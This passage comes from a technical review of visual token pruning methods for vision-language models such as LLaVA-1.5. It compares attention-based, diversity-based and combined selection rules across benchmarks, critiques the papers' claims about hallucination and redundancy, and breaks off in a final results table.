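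Doubling the budget to 128 tokens helps FasterVLM much more than DivPrune. FasterVLM's recall rises to 75.4%, while the share of its captions with an invented object stays at about 46%. DivPrune's recall rises to 78.4%, but its share of captions with an invented object also rises slightly, to 58.6%.

The researchers then replaced part of DivPrune's selection with high-attention tokens and kept the total at 64.

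| Share chosen by attention | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentioned objects | Recall | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% | 21.1 |
| 25% | 50.8% | 16.8% | 74.5% | 15.0 |
| 50% | 46.2% | 14.5% | 73.7% | 14.4 |
| 75% | 45.2% | 14.1% | 70.5% | 13.6 |

An even split between attention and diversity produces nearly as few captions with invented objects as FasterVLM and mentions 4.4 points more of the real objects. Raising the attention share to 75% lowers recall by another 3 points for little benefit. The experiment raises attention and lowers diversity at the same time, so it can't fully separate their effects. But between 25% and 50%, effective rank hardly changes while the share of invented objects falls from 16.8% to 14.5%. Lower diversity, at least as effective rank measures it, is therefore unlikely to fully explain the drop.

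#### Does removing duplicates reduce hallucination?

In the DART paper, Wen and colleagues make a seemingly opposite claim, that removing duplicates may reduce hallucination. They support it with example descriptions in which DART hallucinates less than FastV and the unpruned model, and with small POPE gains from pruning at layer 10 or later. Selected examples don't establish how often DART reduces hallucination, and FastV is a weak baseline. The POPE gains also disappear in DART's normal setting, where it loses 12 points with 64 tokens.

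POPE is also a poor substitute for a captioning test, because a model can lose points for missing a real object as well as for inventing one. DivPrune beats FasterVLM by 85.5 to 77.4 on POPE but does much worse on the captioning test CHAIR. The same objection applies to *Hierarchical and Query-Aware Visual Token Pruning for High-Resolution LVLMs* (2026), which infers from higher POPE scores that removing tokens irrelevant to the question reduces hallucination. DART's effect on captions will be unknown until someone runs it on a test like CHAIR.

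### Mixing importance and redundancy scores

In the paper that compared FastV with random selection, Wen and colleagues also tried to find the best balance between importance and redundancy. They gave each image token the score

*α* × importance + (1 − *α*) × (1 − redundancy)

and varied *α* from 0 to 1. Importance is FastV's attention score. The results at *α* = 1 equal FastV's with 144 tokens, which indicates the budget. The last row adds random selection with the same budget from the paper's main comparison.

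| Weight on importance (*α*) | MME | POPE | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,707 | 82.8 | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| 0.2 | 1,711 | 82.4 | 65.2 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | 1,711 | 81.6 | 65.3 | 54.3 |
| 0.8 | 1,680 | 77.9 | 65.5 | 54.4 |
| 0.9 | 1,688 | 75.6 | 65.7 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 1,689 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 53.6 |
| Random selection | 1,736 | 79.4 | 67.8 | 51.7 |

The POPE score falls by 11 points as importance gets more weight, and most of the loss comes after *α* = 0.7. ScienceQA barely changes, with its best and worst scores differing by about 18 questions out of 2,017. Wen and colleagues conclude that perception tasks such as POPE and MME need low redundancy, while knowledge tasks, in which they include ScienceQA and TextVQA, do best with *α* at 0.8 to 0.9. But in their own results, TextVQA peaks at 0.2. On ScienceQA, random selection beats every mixture, so the slight rise towards 0.9 is not evidence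 that importance helps.

The redundancy term doesn't measure duplication. The paper defines it as the information a token shares with all the others, but the experiment uses the token's cosine similarity to the last input token, which comes after the question. Two identical patches therefore get the same score, and the method keeps both or drops both, as attention ranking does. This means the experiment compares two ways of scoring each token on its own. Position bias is a more likely reason for the drop on POPE. FastV's attention directly favours the bottom of the image, but cosine similarity between token vectors doesn't, because RoPE isn't applied to those vectors.

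### When the question has to guide the selection

DivPrune and [CLS] attention select the same tokens whatever the user asks. This works when most of the picture may matter, but it wastes the token budget when the question concerns one small part of a large input. *Visual Haystacks*, a benchmark by Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2024), asks such questions about sets of ordinary photographs. A typical question asks whether there is a dog in the image that contains a truck. Only one image contains a truck, and some of the others contain dogs, so the model has to find the right image before it can answer. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

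Wen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on this benchmark with 77.8% of the image tokens removed. They also tested a version of FastV that takes its attention scores from the last image token, which comes before the question, so the question can't affect those scores. The first column shows results with only the relevant image.

| Rule | 1 image | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 86.5 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 58.3 | 53.5 |
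| SparseVLM | 81.3 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 54.0 |
| FastV | 76.3 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| FastV without the question | 71.9 | 61.6 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Random | 75.2 | 62.1 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 50.8 |

SparseVLM, which uses the question words to score image tokens, does best by a wide margin. Wen and colleagues emphasise that it matches the unpruned model when there are many images, but with ten images the unpruned model is only 3.5 points above guessing, so the results for two and three images are more informative. With two images, SparseVLM keeps about 80% of the unpruned model's advantage over guessing, while random selection keeps about 60%. With three, SparseVLM keeps all of it and random selection keeps about a third.

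A limited token budget favours a rule that uses the question when only one of several images is relevant. Removing 77.8% of the tokens leaves an average of 128 per image, or 640 for five images. A rule that identified the right image could keep all 576 of that image's tokens. A rule that ignores the question has to share the 640 among all five images.

FastV gains less from the question. Its normal version scores 4.4 points higher than the question-free version with one image and 2.5 higher with three, but slightly lower with two and ten. Each result has a margin of about 1.5 points, so only the lead with one image is clear. The test doesn't include DART, DivPrune or other diversity methods, so it shows the value of the question but not how far diversity would fall short.

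FastV may use the question too early in the model. In *When Text Matters*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how well text-to-image attention identifies the parts of an image that an answer depends on. They took 300 images from each of four benchmarks, with two questions per image, and divided each image into eight regions. They masked one region at a time to measure how much the model's probability of the correct answer depended on it. They compared these effects with the attention each region received, using both the matching question and the other question about the same image. In the early layers, attention agreed only weakly with the effects of masking, and the matching question did little better than the other one. Around the middle of the model, the agreement was much stronger and the matching question had a much larger advantage. The experiment used newer models than LLaVA-1.5,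 but if the same holds there, FastV's layer-2 scores contain little information about the question.

A rule that finds the words of the question in an image can still miss the answer. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, SparseVLM prunes 80% of the tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and keeps the part of a graphic that reads "I was the victim", but drops the number that belongs to it. With SparseVLM, the model keeps less than half of its unpruned score on the full ChartQA benchmark and on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics. ZOO-Prune selects tokens from the image alone. In an example where the question is about a calculator's brand, it keeps the calculator's prominent features but drops the patch with the name. Its TextVQA score falls by 28.8%.

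## How is image content distributed across tokens?

Two pruning rules can score almost the same on a benchmark while keeping mostly different tokens. Song and colleagues measured this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by pruning the same images with [CLS] attention and with CDPruner's diversity rule, which also uses the question. They report overlap as intersection over union, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table also gives the overlap expected between two random selections.

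| Benchmark | Attention score, 128 tokens | Diversity score, 128 tokens | Overlap, 128 tokens | Overlap, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 52.8 | 52.6 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| VQAv2 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| MMBench | 62.5 | 63.1 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| GQA | 58.5 | 59.8 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Chance | – | – | 0.125 | 0.059 |

Two random sets of *k* tokens share *k*²/576 tokens on average, which is 28 at a budget of 128 and 7 at a budget of 64. The measured overlaps correspond to roughly 59 to 72 shared tokens at a budget of 128 and 20 to 26 at a budget of 64. The two rules therefore choose different sets, but these share more tokens than random sets would. Overlap falls as the budget shrinks, but chance overlap falls faster, so the overlap relative to chance is higher at 64 tokens than at 128.

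Agreement also depends on the question. In example images, the overlap is 0.24 to 0.31 when the user asks about a prominent object, such as a surfer or a cow. It is 0.07 to 0.15, which is close to chance, when the question is about something in the background, such as a utensil on a hook.

### Do different tokens lead to different answers?

On GQA with 64 tokens, a diversity-only version of Song and colleagues' method answers 58.7% of the questions correctly, and an attention-only version answers 56.0%. Only the diversity version is right on 8.1% of all questions, and only the attention version is right on 5.3%. The two versions therefore differ on 13.4% of questions, or about 1,700 of 12,578, although their overall accuracies are less than three points apart. Two runs of the attention version differed on only 2.4%.

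Song and colleagues conclude that the two rules preserve different useful evidence. The comparison with 2.4% overstates their case, because the two attention runs differ only in which edited copies of the image they use to adjust the scores, so they should keep nearly the same tokens. The same paper provides a stricter comparison, in which slight edits to the image, without pruning, change whether LLaVA-1.5-7B is right on 4.3% to 5.6% of GQA questions. The disagreement between the rules is two to three times as large.

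Some of the disagreement must still come from questions where the model's answer is easily changed. At least one of the two pruned versions is right on 64.0% of questions, while the unpruned model is right on 61.9%. The pruned versions therefore correctly answer some questions that the full model gets wrong, either by luck or because fewer irrelevant tokens interfere. Comparing two random selections of tokens would show how much disagreement comes from using different tokens alone.

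### Attention shifts when the content stays the same

Attention rankings aren't fully stable either. When Song and colleagues changed the colour of an image's padding, added light noise or rescaled the image, the vision encoder's attention shifted noticeably. In their example, patches showing players, a ball and banners kept their high attention, while attention to less informative patches rose and fell.

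In one experiment, each token's stability was measured by dividing the standard deviation of its attention across edited copies of an image by its average attention. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing the unstable ones reduced GQA accuracy less than removing the stable ones. When the token budget was small, removing the unstable tokens also reduced accuracy less than removing the tokens with the lowest attention. Tokens with similar attention scores can therefore differ in how much they contribute to accuracy.

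After such edits, about 70% of the 64 most attended tokens were still in the top 64, against 11% expected by chance. (The paper could also be read as giving this figure for the top 512, but that is impossible because any two sets of 512 out of 576 tokens share at least 87.5%.) Sharing 70% of 64 tokens gives an overlap of 0.54, far higher than the overlap between the tokens selected by attention and those selected by diversity.

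The removal test described earlier showed that the most attended tokens are also useful, and this holds on edited images too. Removing the 128 tokens that ranked highest on the original image lowered the GQA score from 62.3 to 59.3, while removing 128 at random lowered it only to 61.4. The encoder's attention is a noisy but informative measure of importance.

### Measuring how much a token changes the answer

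Attention doesn't show whether the answer depends on a token. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* measures answer information directly. For a given layer and image token *k*, the procedure is:

1. Run the full input up to that layer.
2. Remove every image token except *k*, run the remaining layers, and record the probability *p*ₖ of the first word-piece of the correct answer.
3. Remove *k* as well, run the remaining layers again, and record the probability *p*_text.
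4. The information of token *k* at that layer is *p*ₖ − *p*_text.

Measuring all 576 tokens takes 577 partial runs for each question and layer and requires knowing the correct answer, so this method is useful for research but impractical as a pruning rule.

In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, some image tokens hold much more information about the answer than others. In one example, this information is concentrated in the tokens for a baseball player, and the tokens for the grass hold little. Researchers pruned image tokens from 200 MME samples with several methods and summed the information in the tokens each method kept. Up to about layer 7, most methods kept more information than random selection. DART and DivPrune kept more than FastV, SparseVLM and SGL, which takes its attention scores from a smaller vision-language model. This held whether the methods removed 50%, 75% or 90% of the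 tokens.

From about layer 9, the differences between tokens shrink, and later the average falls to nearly zero. The researchers call the layer where this happens the information horizon. After this layer, they could remove every image token with almost no loss. The horizon's depth varies with the task and the model.

| Model | MME, POPE, ScienceQA | Benchmarks that require reading text |
|---|---|---|
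| LLaVA-1.5-7B | about layer 15 | about layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | about layer 20 | about layer 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | about layer 20 | about layer 34 |

The image tokens still hold content at this depth, but they no longer affect the answer because the text tokens have already drawn what they need from the image. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found evidence that this content remains by converting each image token's vector at each layer into the word that the language model would predict from it. In 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7% of an object's tokens gave the object's name at the best layer. The best layer was on average layer 25.7 of 33, well past the point at which LLaVA-1.5 can do without image tokens on MME.

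### Random pruning in deep layers

Once all image tokens have equally little effect on the answer, no selection rule can do better than random selection. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the pruning methods tested did no better than random selection when 90% of the tokens were removed at any one layer from 16 to 20. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random selection became competitive after layer 21 on MME and after layer 24 on TextVQA.

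The researchers then used an existing method in the early layers and random selection in the deep ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they compared this with removing all remaining image tokens near the end. All versions keep half of the tokens on average over the layers. These are the TextVQA scores:

| Treatment of the last layers | DART | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|
| No further pruning | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| Keep a random quarter of the original tokens from layer 25 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
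| Keep none from layer 26 | 76.3 | 75.8 |

Removing all image tokens at this depth lowers the score by about seven points, so they still matter for reading text, but keeping a random quarter of them is enough to avoid that drop. The useful content evidently spreads evenly across the tokens, making them interchangeable, before it stops affecting the results.

Most of the combined method's apparent gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B comes from a different pruning schedule. With an average of 64 tokens per layer, DART's relative score rises from 83.7% to 91.5%, but the original version keeps about 29 tokens after layer 2, while the combined version keeps about 58 through the middle layers. Removing all image tokens at layer 26 instead of pruning at random gives almost the same result, 91.3%. DivPrune's reported gain of 6.7 points on MMBench also depends on an unusually low starting score of 54.6. Song and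 colleagues list 60.1 at the same budget, which would leave a gain of about one point.

### What answer information misses

Removing the 75% of tokens with the least answer information at layer 10 raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. The researchers infer that uninformative tokens distract the model. In one example, the tokens covering some giraffes have the most answer information, but the model attends mostly to the grass.

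But the measure uses the correct answer, so keeping the highest-scoring tokens can steer the model towards it. This could happen even if all 576 tokens were noise and contained nothing about the image. If each token pushed the model towards or away from the correct answer by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the pushes added up, the total over all the tokens would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 24. The quarter of the tokens with the strongest push towards the correct answer would add up to about 183, so keeping only those would make the model right nearly every time. One test is to rank tokens by how much they support a *wrong* answer and keep the highest-ranked ones. If accuracy fell as sharply as it had risen, the original gain would reflect steering rather than better evidence.

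The measure also scores each token on its own. For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without image tokens and 0.8 with two image tokens together.

| Pair of tokens | Probability with either one | Probability with both | Information of each alone | Loss if one of the pair goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a digit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two halves of a word | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

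A method that ranks tokens by answer information should keep both copies of the digit and drop both halves of the word. The researchers also tried the opposite measure, which removes one token from the full set and records the loss. When they pruned at layer 3, this measure selected tokens no better than the original and often worse, especially when few tokens remained. They attribute this to redundancy, since the other tokens usually make up for any one that is removed.

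DART and DivPrune scored higher even though adding up separate scores gives full credit for every copy of a token, which doesn't reward avoiding duplicates. They must also have kept tokens that are more useful individually, as Wen, Lee and Choi's explanation of DivPrune's preference for distinctive tokens would predict.

The three attention methods in the comparison take their scores from language models, where position bias can distort the scores, and none uses [CLS] attention. Their poor results may only show that this kind of attention estimates importance poorly, so they aren't evidence against ranking by importance in general. A good importance score would help most in the early layers, where a few tokens affect the answer far more than the rest.

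### Where an object's content lies

Very different selections of tokens work about equally well, which is surprising if useful content is so unevenly spread in the early layers. One possible reason is that neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information, so a few from each object are enough. Another is that the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so tokens from elsewhere in the image also contain information about the object. A third is that the benchmarks may require little visual detail.

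Removing an object's own tokens helps separate the first two explanations. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, replaced selected tokens with an average image token just before the language model. They asked the model to list the objects or draw a box around one of them. The table gives the accuracy on 2,248 objects. Its token percentages are for LLaVA-1.5, while in InternVL3.5 the whole object takes up 10% to 13% of the tokens.

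| Tokens replaced | Share | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating | InternVL3.5-8B, naming | InternVL3.5-8B, locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| Object without its outer ring | 3% | 55.3 | 31.7 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| Whole object | 8% | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Object and the ring around it | 14% | 11.3 | 0.7 | 23.7 | 3.8 |
| Random | 8% | 56.6 | 35.1 | 83.1 | 71.7 |
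| Random | 48% | 54.8 | 25.7 | 81.7 | 59.0 |

Replacing the 8% of tokens that show the object harms naming far more than replacing a random 48%, so the rest of the image can't make up for losing the object's tokens. Those tokens are highly redundant, though. LLaVA-1.5 loses less than 3 points on naming when only the outer ring of them remains. It loses just over 3 points when a random 48% of the image's tokens are replaced, which leaves about half of the object's tokens.

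The order of the tokens matters little for naming objects. Shuffling all image tokens raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's naming accuracy slightly, to 62.4, but reduced its accuracy at locating objects to 1.9. Shuffling only the tokens within the object left LLaVA-1.5-7B's location accuracy unchanged but reduced InternVL3.5's from 72.6 to 37.7.

Neo and colleagues had found a similar concentration with small objects covering about 13 tokens. When they replaced these tokens, 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned the object no longer did so in LLaVA-1.5, and 47% in LLaVA-Phi, a related model. Also replacing the ring of neighbouring tokens raised these figures to 72% and 83%, while replacing 40 random tokens removed the object from only 2% and 9% of descriptions. Some of a small object's content evidently reaches the tokens next to it. The LLaVA-1.5 percentages are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests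 they come from about 40 images, far fewer than the 4,318 the paper describes. The LLaVA-Phi results appear to come from many more images, and the three kinds of replacement rank in the same order.

Both studies kept only images in which the model failed to recognise the object after the researchers hid or erased it. The results therefore apply to objects the model can't guess from the surroundings.

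Two selections can share few tokens and still support the same answers because content repeats within objects. An object that covers 8% of the image has about 46 tokens. A random selection of 64 tokens includes at least one of them 99.6% of the time, so two independent selections both include the object in about 99% of cases, although they share only 7 tokens on average. If a sign covers only three patches, one selection includes part of it and the other misses it about 42% of the time. Disagreements between selection rules should therefore be most common on small details.

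### Do a few background tokens summarize the image?

Another kind of mixing could make selections interchangeable. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large vision encoders produce a few tokens with unusually long vectors, usually on plain background patches that resemble their neighbours. In DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, about 2.4% of tokens have these long vectors.

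The researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the vectors contain.

| Classifier's task | Ordinary token | Long-vector token | [CLS] token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Model of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A long-vector token contains less information about its own patch than other patch tokens do, but almost as much about the whole image as the summary token. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store global information. When they added spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons.

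*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) qualifies the storage explanation. In that study, the long-vector tokens are associated more with structure and texture, while trained registers are associated more with high-level concepts.

Replacing such tokens hardly affects LLaVA, which suggests that it doesn't rely on them for its overview of an image. If it did, a selection might only need to include a few of them. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the 1% of tokens with the longest vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming accuracy went from 58.1 to 59.5. When Neo and colleagues replaced about three such tokens, the object disappeared from only 5% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions.

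These tests show that the model can do without the long-vector tokens when the object's own tokens remain. The long-vector tokens may still contain useful information, but they can't explain why random selection works, because if an image has three of them, a random selection of 64 tokens misses all three about 70% of the time.

### How far does the encoder spread content?

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026) found that image tokens become more alike as they pass through the vision encoder. In the early layers, tokens from the same part of the image are more similar than tokens from different parts. By layer 23, this difference has almost disappeared, and the effective rank has dropped sharply. The researchers suggest this loss of local distinctions could explain why models tolerate missing visual evidence.

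Much of the similarity between image tokens may come from a component they all share, so high similarity doesn't prove that every token contains information about the whole picture. The object tests also show that mixing between tokens is limited. If the encoder spread an object's content over the whole image, replacing 8% of the tokens couldn't reduce naming accuracy by two thirds.

Comparing token removal with pixel removal could measure how much the encoder mixes content across tokens, since blacking out a patch before encoding prevents its content from reaching other tokens. Lan and colleagues tested both on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Dropping a random 75% of tokens after the encoder lowered accuracy by only about 3%, while blacking out 75% of the image area lowered it from 94% to 76%. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but the second loss is several times larger. Mixing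 may account for some of the gap. The black areas may also contribute, because they can mislead the model or cover an entire object, whereas random dropping would leave a few of its tokens. Blacking out exactly the patches whose tokens are dropped in the other test would make the comparison cleaner.

### How much of the picture do the questions need?

Models can answer many benchmark questions without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answer 66.7% of questions on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered 46% of 4,751 image questions correctly without the image. That figure overstates what a single model can do, since five models have five chances to guess. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that a group of models including LLaVA-1.5 scored 49% to 60% without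 the image and 57% to 94% with it.

Answers on other benchmarks are much harder to guess. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models fell to between 1% and 9% without the image. Guessing also can't explain why different token selections preserve much of the gain from seeing the image. On GQA, 64 random tokens keep 76% of LLaVA-1.5's gain over its no-image score, as calculated earlier.

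LLaVA-1.5-7B can often infer from context that an object is present. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects that were in the picture and then hid the object. The model said "yes" to 97% of the questions with the original images, 87% when the object's exact shape was blacked out, and 71% when a whole box around it was blacked out, which mostly removed the clue given by its outline. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, the model still said "yes" 63% of the time. A selection of tokens could therefore miss the object entirely and lose few points on POPE. MME depends more on the object itself, and covering it with a box cut the "yes" rate there from 74% to 20%.

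#### Shrinking the image instead of pruning it

A low-resolution copy of the image often suffices. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four token-reduction methods with shrinking the image before encoding it. The tests used Qwen2-VL-7B, which produces fewer tokens for smaller images, so shrinking each side to a third removes 88.9% of the tokens. The last column averages the relative scores on eight benchmarks.

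| Method | MMBench | POPE | OCRBench | ChartQA | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 78.9 | 88.4 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 100% |
| Smaller image | 69.0 | 82.9 | 48.8 | 24.8 | 77.6% |
| VisionZip | 62.9 | 83.6 | 25.1 | 48.4 | 72.5% |
| DART | 61.3 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 71.6% |
| PruMerge+ | 62.2 | 84.3 | 22.2 | 44.2 | 71.0% |
| FastV | 65.0 | 77.4 | 25.9 | 32.9 | 70.2% |

The smaller image has the best average score and also scores highest on OCRBench and MMBench. It does worst on ChartQA, probably because the labels become unreadable. Liao and colleagues conclude that many questions need only coarse information. That is probably right, but shrinking also has other advantages. Although it loses detail, every part of the picture still has a token, the tokens form a complete grid, and Qwen2-VL can process images of different sizes. The comparison doesn't include DivPrune, so it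 can't show whether a stronger diversity rule would do as well as shrinking.

The researchers then separated the questions that the full model answered correctly into easy ones, which it still got right with the smaller image, and hard ones, which it didn't. With 75% of the tokens removed, the four methods answered 85% to 87% of the easy questions correctly and 50% to 54% of the hard ones. By definition, the model gets every hard question wrong with the smaller image, so any other method, including guessing, would do better on those questions. The second result therefore doesn't prove, as Liao and colleagues claim, that advanced methods are necessary for questions that require detail.

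The hard questions are more useful for comparing the four methods. Average scores on them range only from 49.8% for VisionZip to 53.6% for DART, but the methods differ much more on individual benchmarks. DART answers 40.2% of the hard OCRBench questions correctly and VisionZip 29.6%, while on ChartQA VisionZip leads by 51.2% to 39.0%.

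## What happens when importance and coverage are combined?

Attention-based and diversity-based rules keep different useful tokens, so a method that uses both might lose less than either alone. Several papers test the same importance score with and without a rule against redundancy, which lets readers estimate how much each signal adds.

### Splitting the budget

The simplest combination gives part of the token budget to each rule, as VisPruner does. *ID-Selection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares VisPruner with the two single-rule methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last row is the paper's own method, which uses both signals at every step.

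| Method | 64 tokens | 32 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FasterVLM (importance) | 94.5% | 90.5% | 82.7% |
| DivPrune (diversity) | 95.1% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| VisPruner (split budget) | 95.4% | 91.0% | 80.8% |
| ID-Selection with [CLS] attention | 96.0% | 93.9% | 90.1% |

Splitting the token budget between importance and coverage works slightly better than either rule alone at 64 tokens but worse than both at 16, probably because each rule then selects too few tokens to be effective. *Why 1 + 1 < 1 in Visual Token Pruning* treats pruning as a covering problem with two targets, the image and the prompt. When the budget is fixed, keeping a token for its closeness to the prompt leaves less room for tokens that would represent more of the image.

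### Subtracting a penalty for redundancy

A method can instead lower a token's score when the kept set already contains something similar. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IDPruner*, borrow a rule from document search, maximal marginal relevance. At each step it adds the token *i* with the highest value of

*λ* × importance(*i*) − (1 − *λ*) × max *s*(*i*, *j*), over *j* in *S*

where *S* is the set kept so far, *s* is cosine similarity, and importance runs from 0 to 1.

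The result can depend heavily on *λ*. In the beach photograph, the rescaled attention scores are 1 for the dog's left cheek, 0.80 for the right cheek, 0.25 for the ball and 0 for the sand. The rule selects the left cheek first. It then adds the right cheek when *λ* = 0.6, the ball when *λ* = 0.54, and the sand when *λ* = 0.5.

Tan and colleagues support the rule with a simulation on 200 images. They used real token vectors from Qwen2.5-VL but drew the importance scores at random. For the same degree of clustering, maximal marginal relevance kept more total importance than a two-stage method that picks dissimilar tokens from a list of high-scoring ones. However, random scores make the task easier than it is with real images, where similar tokens tend to have similar scores. Replacing a near-duplicate with a different token therefore usually loses more importance in real images than it did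 in the simulation.

ID-Selection needs no *λ*. After keeping token *i*, it subtracts exp(−20*d*²) times the score of *i* from every other token's score, where *d* is the cosine distance between the two tokens. The amount subtracted is 97% of the score of *i* for a token with a similarity of 0.96 to *i*, but only 4% for one with a similarity of 0.6, so the penalty falls almost entirely on near-duplicates. In the beach example, the right cheek's score drops from 0.37 to −0.07 after the left cheek is kept, and the ball, still at 0.14, is selected next.

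CDPruner multiplies similarities by relevance to the question, *w*, instead of subtracting. The logarithm of the determinant it maximizes splits into two terms:

2 Σ log *w*(*i*) + log det(*s*), over the tokens in *S*

The first rewards relevance and the second rewards diversity. Because log *w* falls without limit as *w* approaches zero, a token with almost no relevance is rarely selected, however distinctive it is.

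### Weighting coverage by relevance

CoverPruner, by Zhu and colleagues, uses importance to decide which parts of the image most need a representative. It maximizes a weighted form of facility location:

Σ *w*(*i*) × max *c*(*i*, *j*), over *j* in *S*

The sum runs over all image tokens, and *c*(*i*, *j*) is the centred similarity described earlier, which is never below zero. The weight is *w*(*i*) = exp(0.3*r*(*i*)), where *r* is the attention that the question pays to token *i* in the language model's first layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At each step the method adds the token *k* with the largest gain,

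Σ *w*(*i*) × max(0, *c*(*i*, *k*) − *i*'s current coverage)

Suppose the user asks about the ball on the beach, so *r* is 1 for the ball and 0 for everything else. The ball's weight is then 1.35 and the other weights are 1.

| Candidate | Gain at first step, equal weights | Gain at first step, ball weighted | Gain at second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cheek | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| Right cheek | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
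| Ball | 0.92 | 1.24 | kept |
| Sand | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, either cheek would be selected first, because each represents the whole dog and a little of something else. With weights based on the question, the ball is selected first instead. The right cheek is selected second because it covers both cheeks and part of the sand.

Zhu and colleagues then tested ranking and weighting with the same attention signal, on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens.

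| Selection | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by attention | 51.9 | 73.0 |
| Coverage, equal weights | 54.9 | 85.5 |
| Coverage weighted by attention | 55.6 | 86.1 |
| Coverage weighted by the language model's word vectors | 55.2 | 85.6 |
| Coverage weighted by CLIP relevance | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Coverage appears to account for most of the improvement Zhu and colleagues report, although they conclude that relevance works better as a weight than as a ranking. Switching from ranking to unweighted coverage contributes 3.0 of the 3.7 points gained on TextVQA and 12.5 of the 13.1 gained on POPE. The weights could hardly have a larger effect, because no token can count for more than 1.35 times as much as another.

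The ranking in this test is also weak, since first-layer attention favours the bottom of the image. In Huang and colleagues' results, FasterVLM, which ranks by [CLS] attention, matches CoverPruner on reading, with 55.3 on TextVQA, but is still nine points behind it on POPE, with 76.8.

A bad relevance signal can be worse than none, since weighting tokens by CLIP relevance lowers the TextVQA score by 7.6 points compared with equal weights. This is a surprisingly large drop if the CLIP weights also stayed between 1 and 1.35, so the CLIP version may have differed in some other way.

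*QCPruner* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies relevance twice, to the token being represented and to the token that represents it. A patch of sand unrelated to the question therefore gets little credit, even for representing other patches of sand. With 32 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, QCPruner kept 96.1% of the unpruned score, while the best competing method kept 93.9%. But it prunes only after the eighth of the language model's 32 layers, so at this budget it processes an average of 168 image tokens per layer, about five times as many as a method that prunes before the language model.

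QCPruner also has a setting for how much to ignore the question, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Using separate calibration data, He and colleagues chose 0 for the LLaVA image models, 0.4 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.5 for a video model.

### What diversity adds to a better score

The attention of the language model's middle layers identifies what a question is about much better than early attention does, but computing it means running every image token through those layers first. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning*, trained a small network to predict it in advance. The method, MAP, works as follows:

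1. For each training example, run the model with the real question and again with "What is shown in this image?"
2. Find the layer where the attention to the image differs most between the two runs.
3. Train the small network to reproduce that layer's attention from the vectors that enter the language model.
4. When pruning, keep the tokens with the highest predicted attention, then fill the remaining places one at a time. Each new token has the highest product of predicted attention and the length of the part of its vector that the kept tokens don't already span.

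Choosing the layer separately for each question helps. In a test of 1,000 questions about objects in known positions, step 2 chose the layer that best located the object for 48% of them, while the best fixed layer was the right choice for 23%. With 64 tokens, the network trained this way reached a relative score of 97.4%, compared with 96.6% for the best network trained on a fixed layer.

Sun and colleagues then removed the diversity part of step 4 and ranked tokens by predicted attention alone. The table shows their results on LLaVA-1.5-7B alongside the same kind of comparison for [CLS] attention, where FasterVLM only ranks tokens and ID-Selection adds the penalty. The two tests use different sets of benchmarks, so only the gains are comparable.

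| Importance score | Tokens | Ranking alone | With diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted middle-layer attention | 128 | 98.0% | 98.3% | 0.3 |
| | 64 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 0.5 |
| | 32 | 94.2% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
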